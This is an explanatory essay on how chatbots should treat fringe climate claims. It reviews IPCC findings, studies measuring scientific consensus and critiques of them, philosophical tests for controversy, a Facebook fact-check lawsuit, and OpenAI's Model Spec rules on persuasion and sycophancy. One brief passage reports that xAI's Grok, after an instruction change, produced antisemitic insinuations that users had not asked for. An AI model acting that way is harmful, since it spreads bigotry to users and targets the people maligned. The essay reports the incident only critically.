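# Should a Chatbot Present Fringe Positions on Climate Change as Legitimate?

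## What do climate scientists agree on, and which positions are fringe?

Climate change is the long-term shift in the Earth's temperature and weather, and most public argument about it concerns the warming since the nineteenth century. Nearly all researchers in the field conclude that human activity, mainly burning coal, oil and gas, is causing that warming. A conclusion this widely accepted because independent lines of evidence support it is called a scientific consensus. A small number of scientists and a larger number of commentators reject it. They hold a fringe position, which is a claim about the physical world that very few experts in the field accept and that the weight of evidence contradicts.

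Companies that make chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude have to decide how the programs should handle this disagreement when users ask about the climate. The chatbots could state the consensus as fact, present the minority view as its equal, or do something in between. Much depends on the claim, because "climate change" covers many separate claims, and experts agree on some far more than on others.

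### What the IPCC concludes

The usual reference point for what climate scientists agree on is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. Its authors read the published literature and rate how strongly it supports each finding. Experts and governments reviewed three drafts of the physical-science volume of the Sixth Assessment Report and submitted more than 70,000 comments, according to Carbon Brief's *In-depth Q&A*. Government delegates then approved the short summary line by line.

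That summary, by Allan, Arias and colleagues (2021), in *Climate Change 2021*, calls it "unequivocal that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land". The average surface temperature in 2011–2020 was 1.09°C above the average for 1850–1900, which stands in for pre-industrial conditions. The summary estimates the human contribution for a slightly earlier decade, 2010–2019, when observed warming was 1.06°C. Its best estimate is 1.07°C, with a likely range of 0.8 to 1.3°C. By that best estimate, people caused essentially all of the warming. Greenhouse gases probably added between 1.0 and 2.0°C, while other human influences, mainly fine particles in air pollution, offset up to 0.8°C. The sun and volcanoes changed the temperature by no more than about 0.1°C in either direction.

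In IPCC reports, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, "extremely likely" at least 95% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. The IPCC uses a separate five-step scale, from very low to very high confidence, to rate the underlying evidence and how far it agrees. It states some findings as fact, without either rating.

The IPCC has grown more certain over time that humans are causing global warming. In 1996 it wrote that "the balance of evidence suggests" a human influence on climate, as Harper (2021) recounts in *New research shows the scientific consensus has strengthened since 2009*. By 2013 it considered it "extremely likely" that human influence was the dominant cause of warming since the mid-twentieth century. Carbon Brief's *IPCC*, a comparison of the 2013 and 2021 summaries, quotes the IPCC author Ed Hawkins, who called the 2021 wording "a statement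 of fact" and noted that every government had agreed to it. In 2025, however, the US Energy Department published a report that challenges parts of mainstream climate science.

The 2013 and 2021 sentences make slightly different claims. "Unequivocal" applies to the finding that humans have warmed the planet. The amount of warming they have caused is an estimate with a range, but even the low end, 0.8°C, is three-quarters of the total warming. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) applies the IPCC's methods to more recent years and finds 1.26°C of observed warming for 2016–2025, of which 1.24°C is human-induced.

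### How researchers have measured the agreement

The IPCC weighs evidence and does not poll scientists, but other researchers have tried to measure the level of agreement. Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying the Consensus on Anthropogenic Global Warming in the Scientific Literature*, collected the abstracts of 11,944 peer-reviewed papers from 1991 to 2011 that matched a search for "global warming" or "global climate change". Volunteers from Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts climate misinformation, placed each abstract on a seven-step scale from explicit endorsement of human-caused warming to explicit rejection. Two people rated each abstract without seeing the authors' names or the journal, and a third settled any disagreements that remained after discussion. Two-thirds of the abstracts took no position on the cause. Of those that did, 97.1% endorsed human causation,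 the source of the familiar "97%" figure.

In *Comment on 'Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming'* (2016), the economist Richard Tol objected that the study by Cook and colleagues omitted tests for systematic differences between raters, left many abstracts unaccounted for and did not explain how it kept the raters independent. These objections concern procedure, and Tol added that resolving them would establish the study as "our best estimate of the consensus". As one check from outside the rating team, Cook and colleagues asked scientists to rate their own full papers on the same scale. Among the papers that took a position, 97.2% endorsed human causation. Only 14% of the scientists contacted replied, so the check is useful but not conclusive.

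Lynas, Houlton and Perry (2021), in *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change*, repeated the exercise on newer work. They drew 3,000 papers at random from 88,125 published between 2012 and November 2020, and excluded 282 that were not climate research proper. They found that four of the remaining 2,718 rejected human causation, so 99.85% (1 − 4/2,718) did not.

The calculation counts abstracts that take no position as agreement, and most of the abstracts took none. *Ninety-Nine Percent?* (2023), a critique from scientists at four Israeli institutions, calls this circular because the method assumes the consensus it sets out to measure. If only the 892 abstracts that explicitly or implicitly endorse human causation are counted as agreement, the figure drops to about 32%. The critics argue that the data can only place the consensus somewhere between 32% and the original figure.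 They also suspected that sceptical authors tone down their abstracts to get past reviewers. To test this, they took 50 papers whose full text rejects the mainstream account and scored the abstracts by the same scheme. About 54% were rated neutral or implicitly supportive. Two raters working separately gave the same score only 42% of the time.

Lynas and colleagues had anticipated the point about papers that state no position. They argue that geologists rarely restate their belief in plate tectonics, and that a researcher who doubted that humans are changing the climate would be unlikely to publish on the impacts without raising the question. They also report 99.53% agreement when those papers are left out. The critics' experiment weakens the result less than it first appears to. If 54% of sceptical papers do pass as neutral or supportive, the four that were identified would be the other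 46%, and the sample would contain about nine sceptical papers, or 0.3%. The critics themselves write that their test does not show that half of the neutral papers are sceptical, and that some degree of consensus "seems to be plausible".

They have a stronger case about vagueness. Only 19 of the abstracts in the sample state outright that humans are the primary cause of recent warming. The other endorsements say or imply that humans are causing warming, but not how much. Cook's team had also deliberately counted abstracts that didn't specify the human share. According to Skeptical Science, they did so because the public doubts the more basic point that humans are causing warming at all.

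For *Consensus revisited* (2021), Myers, Doran and colleagues invited 10,929 geoscientists at academic and research institutions to take a survey, and 2,780 responded. Between 91% and 100% agreed that the Earth is getting warmer mostly because of human activity, depending on how the researchers defined expertise, and agreement generally rose with expertise. Among the 153 respondents whose publication records confirmed them as climate experts, 98.7% agreed, as did everyone in that group who had published at least 20 climate papers in the previous five years. Three-quarters of the people invited did not respond, but those who disagree would have to be far more likely not to respond for geoscientists to be truly split.

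The three studies are less independent than they look. John Cook, who led the 2013 study, is also an author of the 2021 survey and commented on a draft of the Lynas paper. A count of papers is also only evidence of what scientists think, and cannot prove anything about the atmosphere. The overall result is still hard to dismiss because the IPCC reached the same conclusion from different evidence, namely temperature records, ocean heat, ancient climates and physics.

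### Settled findings, open questions and political choices

The consensus studies ask about one thing, the cause of the warming. For a chatbot it helps to sort climate claims into three groups.

Climate scientists have settled some questions. The planet is warming, and human emissions are the main reason. It is virtually certain that heatwaves have become more frequent and intense over most land since the 1950s, and sea level rose by about 20 centimetres between 1901 and 2018. Claims that the warming has stopped, or that the sun is causing it, contradict these findings.

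Experts still disagree about some other important questions, such as equilibrium climate sensitivity, which is how much the planet would eventually warm if the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air doubled and stayed there. Allan and colleagues give a best estimate of 3°C, a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C and a very likely range of 2 to 5°C. Two researchers who argue for 2.5°C and 4°C are having an ordinary professional dispute, but someone who argues for 1°C is outside it. The boundary can also move. The IPCC's previous assessment gave a likely range of 1.5 to 4.5°C, so a value of 1.7°C was respectable in 2013 but fell outside even the very likely range eight years later.

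Extreme weather is uneven in the same way. The IPCC divides the inhabited world into 45 regions and asks in each whether a given extreme has changed since the 1950s:

| Type of extreme | Increase | Decrease | Evidence disagrees | Too little data or research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot extremes | 41 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Heavy rain | 19 | 0 | 8 | 18 |
| Drought affecting crops and ecosystems | 12 | 1 | 28 | 4 |

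The IPCC finds it likely that the share of tropical cyclones that are major storms has grown over the past four decades, but it has low confidence in any long-term trend in the total number. This evidence does not support the claim that "hurricanes are becoming more frequent everywhere because of climate change," and the evidence on heatwaves contradicts the claim that "heatwaves are no worse than they used to be."

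Tipping points, thresholds past which part of the climate system changes in a way that is hard to reverse, are also an unsettled subject. In an October 2026 article reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *Seven of 16 planetary vital signs are at record extremes, scientists report* (2026), Ripple and colleagues write that recent changes are "raising concerns" about crossing them. This warning from alarmed scientists deserves a hearing, but it includes no dates. The same article puts warming since 2010 at 0.36°C per decade, while Forster and colleagues arrive at 0.27°C by a different method. How fast the warming is speeding up remains unsettled. A chatbot that told users that science has fixed the year of an unstoppable collapse would be as far outside the evidence as one that told them the warming is natural. Presenting the IPCC's highest-emissions scenario as a forecast is a subtler mistake of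 the same kind, since the IPCC did not assess how likely its scenarios are.

The last group consists of questions about values and policy, such as how fast to cut emissions, who should pay, and how much today's poor should give up for people not yet born. Physical findings are relevant to all of these questions but can't settle them alone. Ripple and colleagues point out that the communities least responsible for past emissions are suffering early and severe harm. This factual claim is a strong reason in an argument about who owes what, but the conclusion also depends on a view about fairness.

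Researchers sometimes blur the line between what causes warming and how to respond to it. Lynas and colleagues conclude that their study helps to put the urgency of eliminating greenhouse gas emissions beyond scientific doubt, but a count of papers on the cause of warming can't do that. *A Reply to Cook and Oreskes on Climate Science Consensus Messaging* reports that even two leading advocates of publicising the consensus agree that working out a policy response takes more than public belief in the consensus.

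### What contrarians actually claim

People who reject mainstream positions on climate do not confine themselves to one of these groups. Coan, Boussalis and colleagues (2021) set out the most widely used classification of their arguments, CARDS, in *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change*. They read thousands of paragraphs from conservative think tanks and contrarian blogs and sorted the claims into five categories, with 27 sub-claims and 49 finer ones. Researchers still use the scheme, for example in *Retrieving Climate Change Disinformation by Narrative* (2026). An example from each category shows the range of claims it covers.

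| CARDS category | Example | Where the example falls |
|---|---|---|
| Global warming is not happening | Extreme weather isn't increasing | False for heatwaves, open for the number of tropical cyclones |
| Human greenhouse gases are not causing it | The warming is a natural cycle | Contradicts a settled finding |
| Climate impacts are not bad | Climate sensitivity is low | Open between about 2 and 5°C, fringe well below that |
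| Climate solutions won't work | Climate policies do more harm than good | A policy question, with factual parts such as cost |
| Climate science and the climate movement are unreliable | Climate models are uncertain | True, but no reason to dismiss the science as a whole |

CARDS is a list of claims contrarians make and should not be used as a list of falsehoods. Coan and colleagues say they did not assess whether each claim is true. By their account, most claims in the first three categories rest on faulty reasoning and count as misinformation, which they define as false or misleading factual claims, regardless of intent. Other claims are accurate but used misleadingly. For example, it may be cold today, but that does not show that the planet isn't warming. A few claims are consistent with mainstream thinking. Many people who accept the science also say that capturing carbon dioxide and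 storing it underground is unproven.

Across 255,449 documents from 1998 to 2020, outright denial of warming or its seriousness held steady or shrank as a share of the claims, while attacks on climate policy and clean energy grew. A chatbot built only to catch outright denial would miss these attacks.

### Four things "legitimate" can mean

"Presenting a view as legitimate" is also ambiguous. A chatbot can treat the claim that the sun is causing today's warming in four ways. It can describe the claim, reporting that some writers believe it and giving their reasons. It can argue for the claim on request, such as by writing a speech for a student who has to defend it in a debate. It can give the claim equal standing, presenting the solar and human explanations as if the evidence supported them about equally. Or it can endorse the claim, telling the user in its own voice that the sun is responsible.

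A chatbot can do any of these without doing the others. A description becomes a weight-of-evidence answer when it also says how much expert support and evidence each side has. Readers of such an answer should not come away thinking that the field is split. Without that information, a description tends to give the positions equal standing. For a claim like this one, that produces false balance, the equal treatment of positions whose evidence is very unequal. Equal standing may be right for a question that is open among experts, such as whether climate sensitivity is nearer 2.5 or 4°C.

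### Where a chatbot's answer comes from

How a chatbot treats fringe positions on climate change depends on its training, its instructions and any web pages it retrieves. A company first trains a language model to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, which makes common and consistent statements likelier than rare ones. Developers then tune the model with worked examples and people's ratings of its answers. The company also writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Many chatbots can also search the web, which pulls their answers towards whatever the retrieved pages support. In *Consensus machines*, a 2025 essay for Skeptical Science, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather argues that the net effect usually favours mainstream science, and that users have to work to get most models to express doubt about climate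 change. But the "consensus" in a model comes from its training text and tuning, not a vote of experts, and the phrasing of a question or the company's instructions can shift its answers. When xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, instructed its chatbot Grok in 2025 not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims so long as they were well substantiated, Grok soon produced antisemitic insinuations that users hadn't asked for.

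## What separates misinformation from a controversial claim?

A chatbot that stays neutral on some disputed claims but not others needs a way to tell misinformation from controversial claims, on which informed people disagree because the evidence is unsettled or because they weigh values differently. If it were neutral on every disputed claim, it would give "the sun is causing the warming" equal standing with the IPCC's findings, and if it were never neutral, it would take sides on how much a country should spend to cut its emissions. Researchers, philosophers, fact-checkers and at least one court have tried to distinguish the two kinds of claim, with different results.

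### Definitions of misinformation

Researchers have no agreed definition of misinformation. One review of health research found 75 definitions of misinformation and related terms, according to the National Academies' *Understanding and Addressing Misinformation About Science* (2025). The National Academies advise the US government on science, and the committee that wrote the report defined misinformation as anything that "asserts or implies" a claim inconsistent with "the weight of accepted scientific evidence at the time". The committee also considered several simpler tests, and its reasons for not relying on them alone apply to climate change too.

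Scientists revise their conclusions, so the committee judges whether a claim is misinformation by comparing it with the evidence available at the time. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the consensus was that the virus spread through surfaces, and it later shifted to spread through the air. Someone who repeated the surface theory in the first weeks was wrong but was not spreading misinformation. A test based only on falsity would also count common simplifications as misinformation. Doctors call anticoagulants "blood thinners", which is inaccurate, and teachers compare greenhouse gases to a blanket, which is poor physics. The committee accepts that such simplifications can help people understand, and that no sharp line separates the helpful ones from the misleading ones.

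Conflict with expert consensus is easier to check, since anyone can look up what the IPCC concluded. The committee agrees that consensus matters, but it looks to the evidence behind it. One well-designed randomised trial can outweigh several observational studies, so counting papers or experts is not enough. The committee also warns that consensus partly reflects power, since journals, funders and expert bodies have more resources than dissenters. Scientists have sometimes promoted serious errors, such as the idea that some races are genetically superior. On the cause of recent warming, the evidence supports the consensus. The two are more likely to differ in a young field where most experts share an assumption that few have tested.

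The committee left intent out of its definition of misinformation because intent belongs to the speaker, not the claim, and is hard to establish once many people have repeated the claim. It treats disinformation, which people spread knowing it is false, as a type of misinformation. Intent is also of little use to a chatbot, because a user who asks whether the sun explains the warming may be repeating a lobbyist's claim in good faith and needs the same facts as the lobbyist.

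Some researchers also require a claim to be potentially harmful, and social media companies often build their rules around harm. The committee left this requirement out too, partly because researchers are still working out how much harm misinformation does. A harm test can also lead people to treat equally false claims about climate differently. Those who want faster emissions cuts may see a claim that downplays the danger as harmful and one that exaggerates it as useful.

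True statements that mislead are the hardest to classify. In 2022 *The Washington Post* ran the headline "Vaccinated people now make up a majority of COVID deaths". This was true because the overwhelming majority of the most vulnerable people had been vaccinated. Anti-vaccine groups shared it widely, which suggested that they took it to mean the vaccines didn't work. By the committee's definition, that implication is misinformation. The committee wants evidence that a true statement actually misleads people before anyone calls it misleading, because the same sentence can inform one reader and mislead another. A chatbot rarely has such evidence, so it has to infer what a sentence implies from the conversation around it.

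The committee also warns against calling a difference in values "misinformation." Doctors have long argued over whether breast cancer screening should start at 40 or 50, and each side has accused the other of spreading misinformation or giving unethical advice. Yet the data support either recommendation. Those who prefer 40 are willing to accept more false alarms to catch more cancers, while those who prefer 50 want to avoid unnecessary treatment and save scarce resources.

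### Which questions should teachers leave open?

Teachers faced this problem long before chatbots existed. Philosophers of education call teaching "directive" when the teacher means to guide students towards a particular belief, and "non-directive" when the teacher stays neutral. They generally agree that controversial questions call for non-directive teaching, but they disagree about what makes a question controversial.

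The best-known answer is the epistemic criterion, which says that a question is controversial if people can hold contrary views on it without being contrary to reason. Robert Dearden proposed it, and the British philosopher Michael Hand later defended it. Aldridge (2026), in *Reading Task*, a guide for students, explains how Hand argued for the criterion and compared it with two rivals in a 2007 paper on whether schools should treat the morality of homosexuality as an open question.

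Under the behavioural criterion, a question is controversial whenever people disagree about it. Hand objects that this counts too many questions as controversial, because some people believe the Earth is flat and no school should be neutral about that. The same objection applies to the cause of global warming. A chatbot that followed the behavioural criterion would also have to change its answer whenever public opinion shifted, even if scientists had learned nothing new.

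Under the political criterion, a moral question is controversial if the state's public values, meaning its commitment to basic rights and liberties, neither commend nor condemn an answer. Hand accepts this as a sensible limit on what a government may force people to do, but not on what a school may teach. For example, the state should not dictate what people eat, but schools rightly encourage healthy eating. He argues that such teaching is not coercion, because teachers who have the better reasons can hope that students will accept the view on its merits.

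The political criterion fits climate science poorly, because a commitment to basic rights implies nothing about what is heating the atmosphere. Either the criterion does not apply to physical questions, or it makes all of them controversial. It is more useful for climate policy, where people disagree about how far a government may restrict one person's choices to protect another. Some philosophers would keep a version of it and limit what schools teach to what politically reasonable citizens can accept. Tillson (2023) replies in *On Deciding The Aims and Content of Public Schooling* that such a limit either has absurd consequences or undermines itself when its defenders try to avoid those consequences.

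Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy argue that schools should prepare students for the debates citizens are having, even when one of the positions is irrational. That is a good reason for a chatbot to explain what climate sceptics believe and why, since its users will meet those arguments, but it doesn't justify giving the arguments equal standing.

Hand's criterion gives the clearest results on climate. The cause of recent warming is not controversial, because no one can reject the human explanation without setting aside most of the evidence. Whether climate sensitivity is nearer 2.5 or 4°C is controversial, and so is how quickly to cut emissions. A book reviewed in Education Next's *On Teaching Controversy* reaches a similar result. It separates questions that divide experts from those that divide only the public, puts global warming in the public-only group, and advises teachers not to stay neutral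 on it.

The weak point of Hand's criterion is the phrase "contrary to reason". A person who has read only sceptical websites may be reasoning well from bad information. The criterion works for climate only if it tests the position against the whole body of evidence, rather than testing how well the person who holds it reasons. Somebody then has to judge that evidence, and most people have to rely on experts for that. Bryan Warnick and Spencer Smith object that defenders of the criterion oversimplify the choice, and recommend "soft-directive" teaching, which lies between endorsing a position and staying neutral. Hand (2025), in *Revisited*, surveys the objections of the past 17 years and still defends the criterion.

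A chatbot differs from a teacher because many of its users are adults who did not ask for instruction, and it knows little about them. But if Hand is right that directive teaching is acceptable because it works through reasons, a chatbot that states a finding as fact should also be ready to show the evidence for it.

### When does scientific dissent do harm?

Philosophers of science disagree about which objections to a consensus damage research. Most dissent is useful, since even mistaken critics can expose weak points in an accepted theory. But in *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt*, Biddle and Leuschner (2015) argue that some climate dissent damages research by forcing scientists to answer the same poor objections repeatedly and making some of them afraid to state conclusions as firmly as they think the evidence warrants.

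Their first example is the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that, by their account, offered $10,000 to scientists whose results contradicted the IPCC's fourth assessment. This looks wrong, but they find it surprisingly hard to explain why. Scientists often set out to get a particular result, and they expect results that fit an accepted theory. A financial motive isn't enough to condemn research either, because the desire for money or fame can lead scientists to spread out across more lines of inquiry than the desire for truth alone would. A purely political or commercial motive would be worse, but some sceptics sincerely believe what they write, and outsiders can rarely prove what motivates a scientist.

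Biddle and Leuschner therefore turn to inductive risk, the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. The more serious a mistake would be, the more evidence it makes sense to demand. Manufacturers need less proof that a batch of belt buckles is sound than that a drug has no serious side effects. People with a stake in the answer can exploit this. About 90% of government-funded studies of low doses of bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, linked it to harm, while none of the industry-funded studies did. Some of the industry studies used a strain of rat that is unusually insensitive to oestrogen, the hormone the chemical resembles. This made harm harder to detect and went against accepted practice in toxicology.

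On their account, dissent from a hypothesis damages science if four conditions hold together:

- Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences outside science.
- The dissenting research violates established scientific standards.
- The research avoids risks to producers at the expense of risks to the public.
- Those two kinds of risk fall largely on different people.

Biddle and Leuschner apply this to the "hockey stick", a graph by Michael Mann, Raymond Bradley and Malcolm Hughes that shows a sharp rise in northern temperatures in the twentieth century after centuries of smaller changes. In 2005 Stephen McIntyre and Ross McKitrick argued that the way the three had processed tree-ring data produced the shape. Biddle and Leuschner reply that the critics had thrown out a real warming pattern as if it were noise. US congressman Joe Barton then cited press coverage of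 the criticism in letters demanding Mann's funding sources, computer code and research history. Mann later called the response "a major time sink". Much of this history comes from Mann's own book and so largely gives his side, although Biddle and Leuschner also cite a later paper by other researchers that supports him on the statistics.

Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann reject the four conditions and argue that nobody has yet found a criterion that reliably picks out bad dissent. *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?* (Miller 2021) sets out their objections. People who deny that HIV causes AIDS, or who wrongly call childhood vaccines unsafe, are clear examples of harmful dissenters, but their claims hurt drug companies and so fail the condition about producers. Climate denial helps oil companies but hurts producers of renewable energy. The condition about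 standards is hard to apply because the two sides often disagree about whether anyone has broken them. One group sees a signal where another sees noise, roughly as in the hockey-stick dispute.

Biddle and Leuschner claimed only that their conditions are sufficient, so missing a few cases does not refute their account, though it does make it less useful as a filter. Miller proposes three replacement conditions, each sufficient to condemn dissent: an illegitimate political process produced it, accepting it would distribute the risks unjustly, or the researchers set their standard of evidence outside a workable range. As an example of bad standards, he describes an industry test of genetically modified corn. Almost all the ladybirds that ate the corn had died after eight days, so in the next trial the researcher stopped recording after seven and declared the corn safe.

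Miller's version has its own difficulty when the two sides disagree about who is at risk. People who deny that HIV causes AIDS believe the treatment makes patients ill, so they would say that giving the drugs imposes the unjust risk. Miller answers that we should adopt whichever view is more likely to rest on knowledge. That seems right, but it means settling the scientific question before using the test.

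Philosophers also disagree about what to do with bad dissent. De Melo-Martín and Intemann (2014), in *Who's Afraid of Dissent?*, call it "misguided and dangerous" to target dissent as an obstacle to good policy. Nash, in *In defense of "targeting" some dissent about science*, replies that leaving dissent alone can be misguided and dangerous too. Leuschner, in *Is it appropriate to 'target' inappropriate dissent?*, defends a mild form of targeting in which people reveal that dissent was manufactured. A chatbot could do this by reporting who funded a study, provided it also explains what is wrong with the study, because funding alone does not show that a result is false.

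*On epistemically detrimental dissent* offers a simpler account that applies more directly to chatbots. It argues that harmful dissent requires skewed science and effective dissemination to the public, but not hidden agendas or severe consequences. Chatbots don't produce the skewed science, but they can be an effective way to disseminate it, and giving it equal standing would help it spread.

### Critics of the misinformation concept

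Some scholars doubt that misinformation is the right concern. Williams (2022), in *The focus on misinformation leads to a profound misunderstanding*, argues that this focus distracts from more important ways in which information misleads. He also thinks it overlooks demand. Social groups want justifications for the stories they already favour, and writers and broadcasters compete to supply them. On this view, which he develops in *Misinformation is the symptom, not the disease*, debunking and censorship will achieve less than their supporters hope.

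In *Misinformation Mistakes*, the philosopher Eric Winsberg (2024) says he is "extremely skeptical" of recent philosophical work on misinformation and complains that it often mixes questions about knowledge with questions about morality. The screening dispute shows how easily that can happen, because people who feel strongly that a policy is wrong are tempted to call the argument for it misinformation.

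These criticisms create a dilemma for anyone writing rules for a chatbot. If misinformation includes only plainly false statements, it leaves out most of what misleads people about climate, such as true facts used selectively. If it includes everything that might mislead, it covers a great deal of ordinary political argument, and whoever applies the label must use their own judgement. The critics are right about this, but their argument is weaker when applied to specific claims. For example, the claim that the sun is causing the warming is false, even if people want to believe it.

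Defenders of misinformation research can also point to misleading techniques that anyone can check for. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* (John Cook, Stephan Lewandowsky and Ullrich Ecker, 2017) describes the use of "fake experts", people who appear to have relevant expertise but don't. The Leipzig Declaration of 1995 claimed to refute the consensus on climate change and listed 105 signatories. Many of them worked in unrelated fields, and 12 denied having signed it. Readers can see that the list was misleading without knowing the organisers' motives or settling the physics. The paper also reports that the public puts agreement among climate scientists at roughly 57 to 67%, far below the measured figure, and suggests that prominent fake experts are one reason for the gap.

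*On allegations of invasive species denialism*, a paper about a dispute in conservation biology, warns that denial and legitimate criticism can be hard to tell apart, especially when the critics come from another discipline, and that false accusations of denial risk further eroding public trust in science. A chatbot that treats every doubt about climate policy as denial runs the same risk.

### What a court and Facebook made of the line

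US courts face a narrower version of this question in defamation cases, where they have to separate statements of fact, which can be false and therefore unlawful, from opinions, which the First Amendment protects. In *Stossel v. Meta Platforms, Inc. et al* (2022), the US District Court for the Northern District of California applied that distinction to labels on two climate videos.

John Stossel, a journalist with more than a million Facebook followers, posted a video in September 2020 about that year's forest fires in California. He accepted that climate change had made things worse but said that bad policies were "the biggest cause". Facebook labelled the video "Missing Context" and linked to an article by Climate Feedback, a fact-checking website. The article called a simpler claim misleading: "Forest fires are caused by poor management. Not by climate change." Stossel objected that he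 had never said this. In April 2021 he reposted a second video, which questioned what he called climate alarmism, and Facebook labelled it "Partly False".

The label came from a system with six ratings: False, Altered, Partly False, Missing Context, Satire and True. None was for opinion. Outside fact-checkers chose the rating, and Facebook showed posts rated False, Altered or Partly False to fewer people. Facebook also told Stossel that fewer people were seeing the fire video because of its "Missing Context" rating. He said that the video, which had reached nearly 1.2 million views, received almost none after that, and that his advertising income fell by nearly half after the second label.

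The court dismissed Stossel's case. It held that both labels expressed the reviewers' subjective judgement of the videos, and that calling the process a "fact-check" did not make the result a statement of objective fact. The reviewers had also disclosed the facts behind their ratings in linked articles, and Stossel had not identified a false statement in either article. In *Facebook Defeats Lawsuit Over Its Fact-Checking Explanations* (2022), the law professor Eric Goldman describes the ruling as another case in which linking to sources helped make a statement protected opinion.

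A chatbot can't settle whether a claim is controversial by asking what a court would call opinion. In Stossel's case, the court protected a company's ratings as opinions even though the company advertised fact-checking. The court was deciding whether Stossel could sue, not who was right about the fires. A rating like "Partly False" sums up a whole video and involves judgement, whereas "the sun caused most of the warming since 1950" is a single claim that evidence can contradict.

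The case is more useful as a lesson in reading people accurately. Climate Feedback answered a stronger claim than the one Stossel remembered making. He had named climate change as one cause and policy as the bigger one, which is a claim about relative importance. The court thought a reviewer could reasonably hear the stronger claim in the video, but a chatbot would do better to answer what the user actually said.

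### Six claims put to the test

The six real claims below illustrate how the criteria differ. All six are controversial by the behavioural criterion, because people disagree about them or at least about what they imply, but the other criteria don't classify them all the same way.

| Claim | Against the weight of evidence? | Controversial by Hand's criterion? |
|---|---|---|
| CO2 is not the main driver of warming | Yes | No |
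| The climate has always changed | No, but what it implies often is | No, because it is true |
| Climate models run hot | True of some models, false as a general dismissal | Yes, as to which models and by how much |
| Net zero costs more than it is worth | Depends on values as well as evidence | Yes |
| Climate scientists exaggerate for funding | Yes, as an explanation of the consensus | No, in that form |
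| Climate change will end humanity by 2030 | Yes | No |

"CO2 is not the main driver of warming" is the simplest case. Carbon dioxide has contributed more to the warming than any other greenhouse gas, and natural causes have contributed almost nothing. The claim is false, conflicts with the consensus and fails Hand's test, so it is misinformation even when the speaker is sincere. However, a scientist who argued for it in a paper that met the field's standards would be defending a fringe position but would not meet Biddle and Leuschner's conditions for harmful dissent.

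"The climate has always changed" is true, and a geology teacher could say it without misleading anyone. But as an answer to "Why is the planet warming?" it implies that the present warming is natural too, which is false. Climate Feedback's reviewers assessed a similar statement in Stossel's second video, where a guest said that sea levels had been rising for 20,000 years. They called it "imprecise and misleading" because it implied that today's rise was a continuation of past natural changes. Both statements would pass a test of literal truth. The National Academies' definition covers the implication, but only if the context supports reading it that way. A chatbot can avoid this guesswork by agreeing that the climate has always changed and then explaining what is different now.

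The claim that "climate models run hot" also has a factual basis. Several of the models available for the IPCC's 2021 assessment have a climate sensitivity above 5°C, outside the range that the IPCC considers very likely, and the IPCC did not simply average the models to produce its main projections. Climate scientists discuss the problem openly, so a chatbot that labelled the claim as denial would be wrong about the science. The claim becomes misinformation when someone uses it to argue that the warming itself is doubtful. The IPCC's other evidence that humans caused the warming doesn't depend on the hottest models being right.

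The claim "Net zero costs more than it is worth" is about a policy of cutting emissions until removals of greenhouse gases balance what is left. Economists can estimate what clean energy costs and what damage it would prevent, but they can't determine by measurement alone how much a richer future generation's losses should count against a poorer person's energy bill today. The National Academies' warning about values applies here, and the question is controversial by Hand's criterion. A harm test might give the opposite answer, because someone who believes that delay will kill people could classify the claim as dangerous. Particular figures in the argument can still be checked, and a chatbot can correct a false factual claim, such as that net zero has never reduced any country's emissions, without taking a side on the policy.

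The claim that climate scientists exaggerate for funding is hard to test directly because it is about motives. *Foundations of climate change denial* (2025), a study of books that reject climate science, finds that the accusation appears often in them, and describes a belief that scientists manipulate data to frighten the public for personal and professional profit. The accusation has some support, since the National Academies report that exaggerated language has become more common in scientific journals and that successful funding applications sometimes include it. But this is true of many fields, and overselling a grant proposal is very different from inventing a temperature record. Biddle and Leuschner's point that a desire for money does not show the resulting research is wrong applies to climate scientists as well as sceptics. A chatbot that would not dismiss a sceptical paper just because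 an oil company funded it should not accept a dismissal of climate science just because governments funded the research.

"Climate change will end humanity by 2030" comes from the other side of the argument, and the evidence against it is just as clear. The two recent estimates of the rate of warming imply about another 0.1 to 0.15°C by 2030, which would worsen heatwaves and other harms but would not kill everyone. Tests based on harm or motive tend to be too lenient here, because the people who repeat this claim usually mean well and may hope to prompt action. Biddle and Leuschner's account doesn't cover it either, since they describe only dissent that protects producers at the public's expense. Of these tests, only the weight of evidence gives the same result for the exaggeration and the denial.

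## What do AI companies' rules tell a chatbot to say?

Several AI companies publish the rules they want their chatbots to follow. OpenAI has the Model Spec, which covers how the models behind ChatGPT should behave, and Anthropic has a constitution that it uses to train Claude. Anthropic and xAI have also published system prompts. These texts describe what a company intends, which can differ from what its chatbot does. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as a target, usually up to three months ahead of the company's current models. The passages below don't mention climate change, so applying them to it takes some interpretation.

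### How OpenAI's rules changed

OpenAI's first Model Spec, from May 2024, included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind". OpenAI illustrated it with a user who believes the Earth is flat. The model was supposed to say what scientists have concluded and then, if the user insisted, reply that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs. OpenAI gave a reply that went on to list the evidence as an example of a worse response, though it admitted that the question was thorny. Under this rule, if a user insisted that the sun is causing global warming, the model would have stated the scientific consensus once and then stopped arguing.

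OpenAI rewrote the document in February 2025 and dedicated the new version to the public domain so that other developers could adapt it. The relevant chapter is now called "Seek the truth together". In the October 2025 text, OpenAI forbids the model to steer users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own", whether by manipulating them, leaving out viewpoints or refusing to discuss a controversial topic.

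OpenAI has kept part of the old rule. The model may explain that a theory has no evidence behind it, but it should not "try to persuade the user" unless the user asks for persuasion. If someone writes "Taxes are bad. Change my mind", the model should argue for taxes. OpenAI now lists a brush-off as a violation, though it recommended almost the same one for the flat-earther in 2024.

OpenAI also has a rule against sycophancy. The facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question, and the model should not change its stance just to agree. It should therefore give a sceptic who pushes back the same facts as before, without a sustained effort to change their mind. OpenAI doesn't specify the point at which answering objections becomes persuasion, which matters in a long argument.

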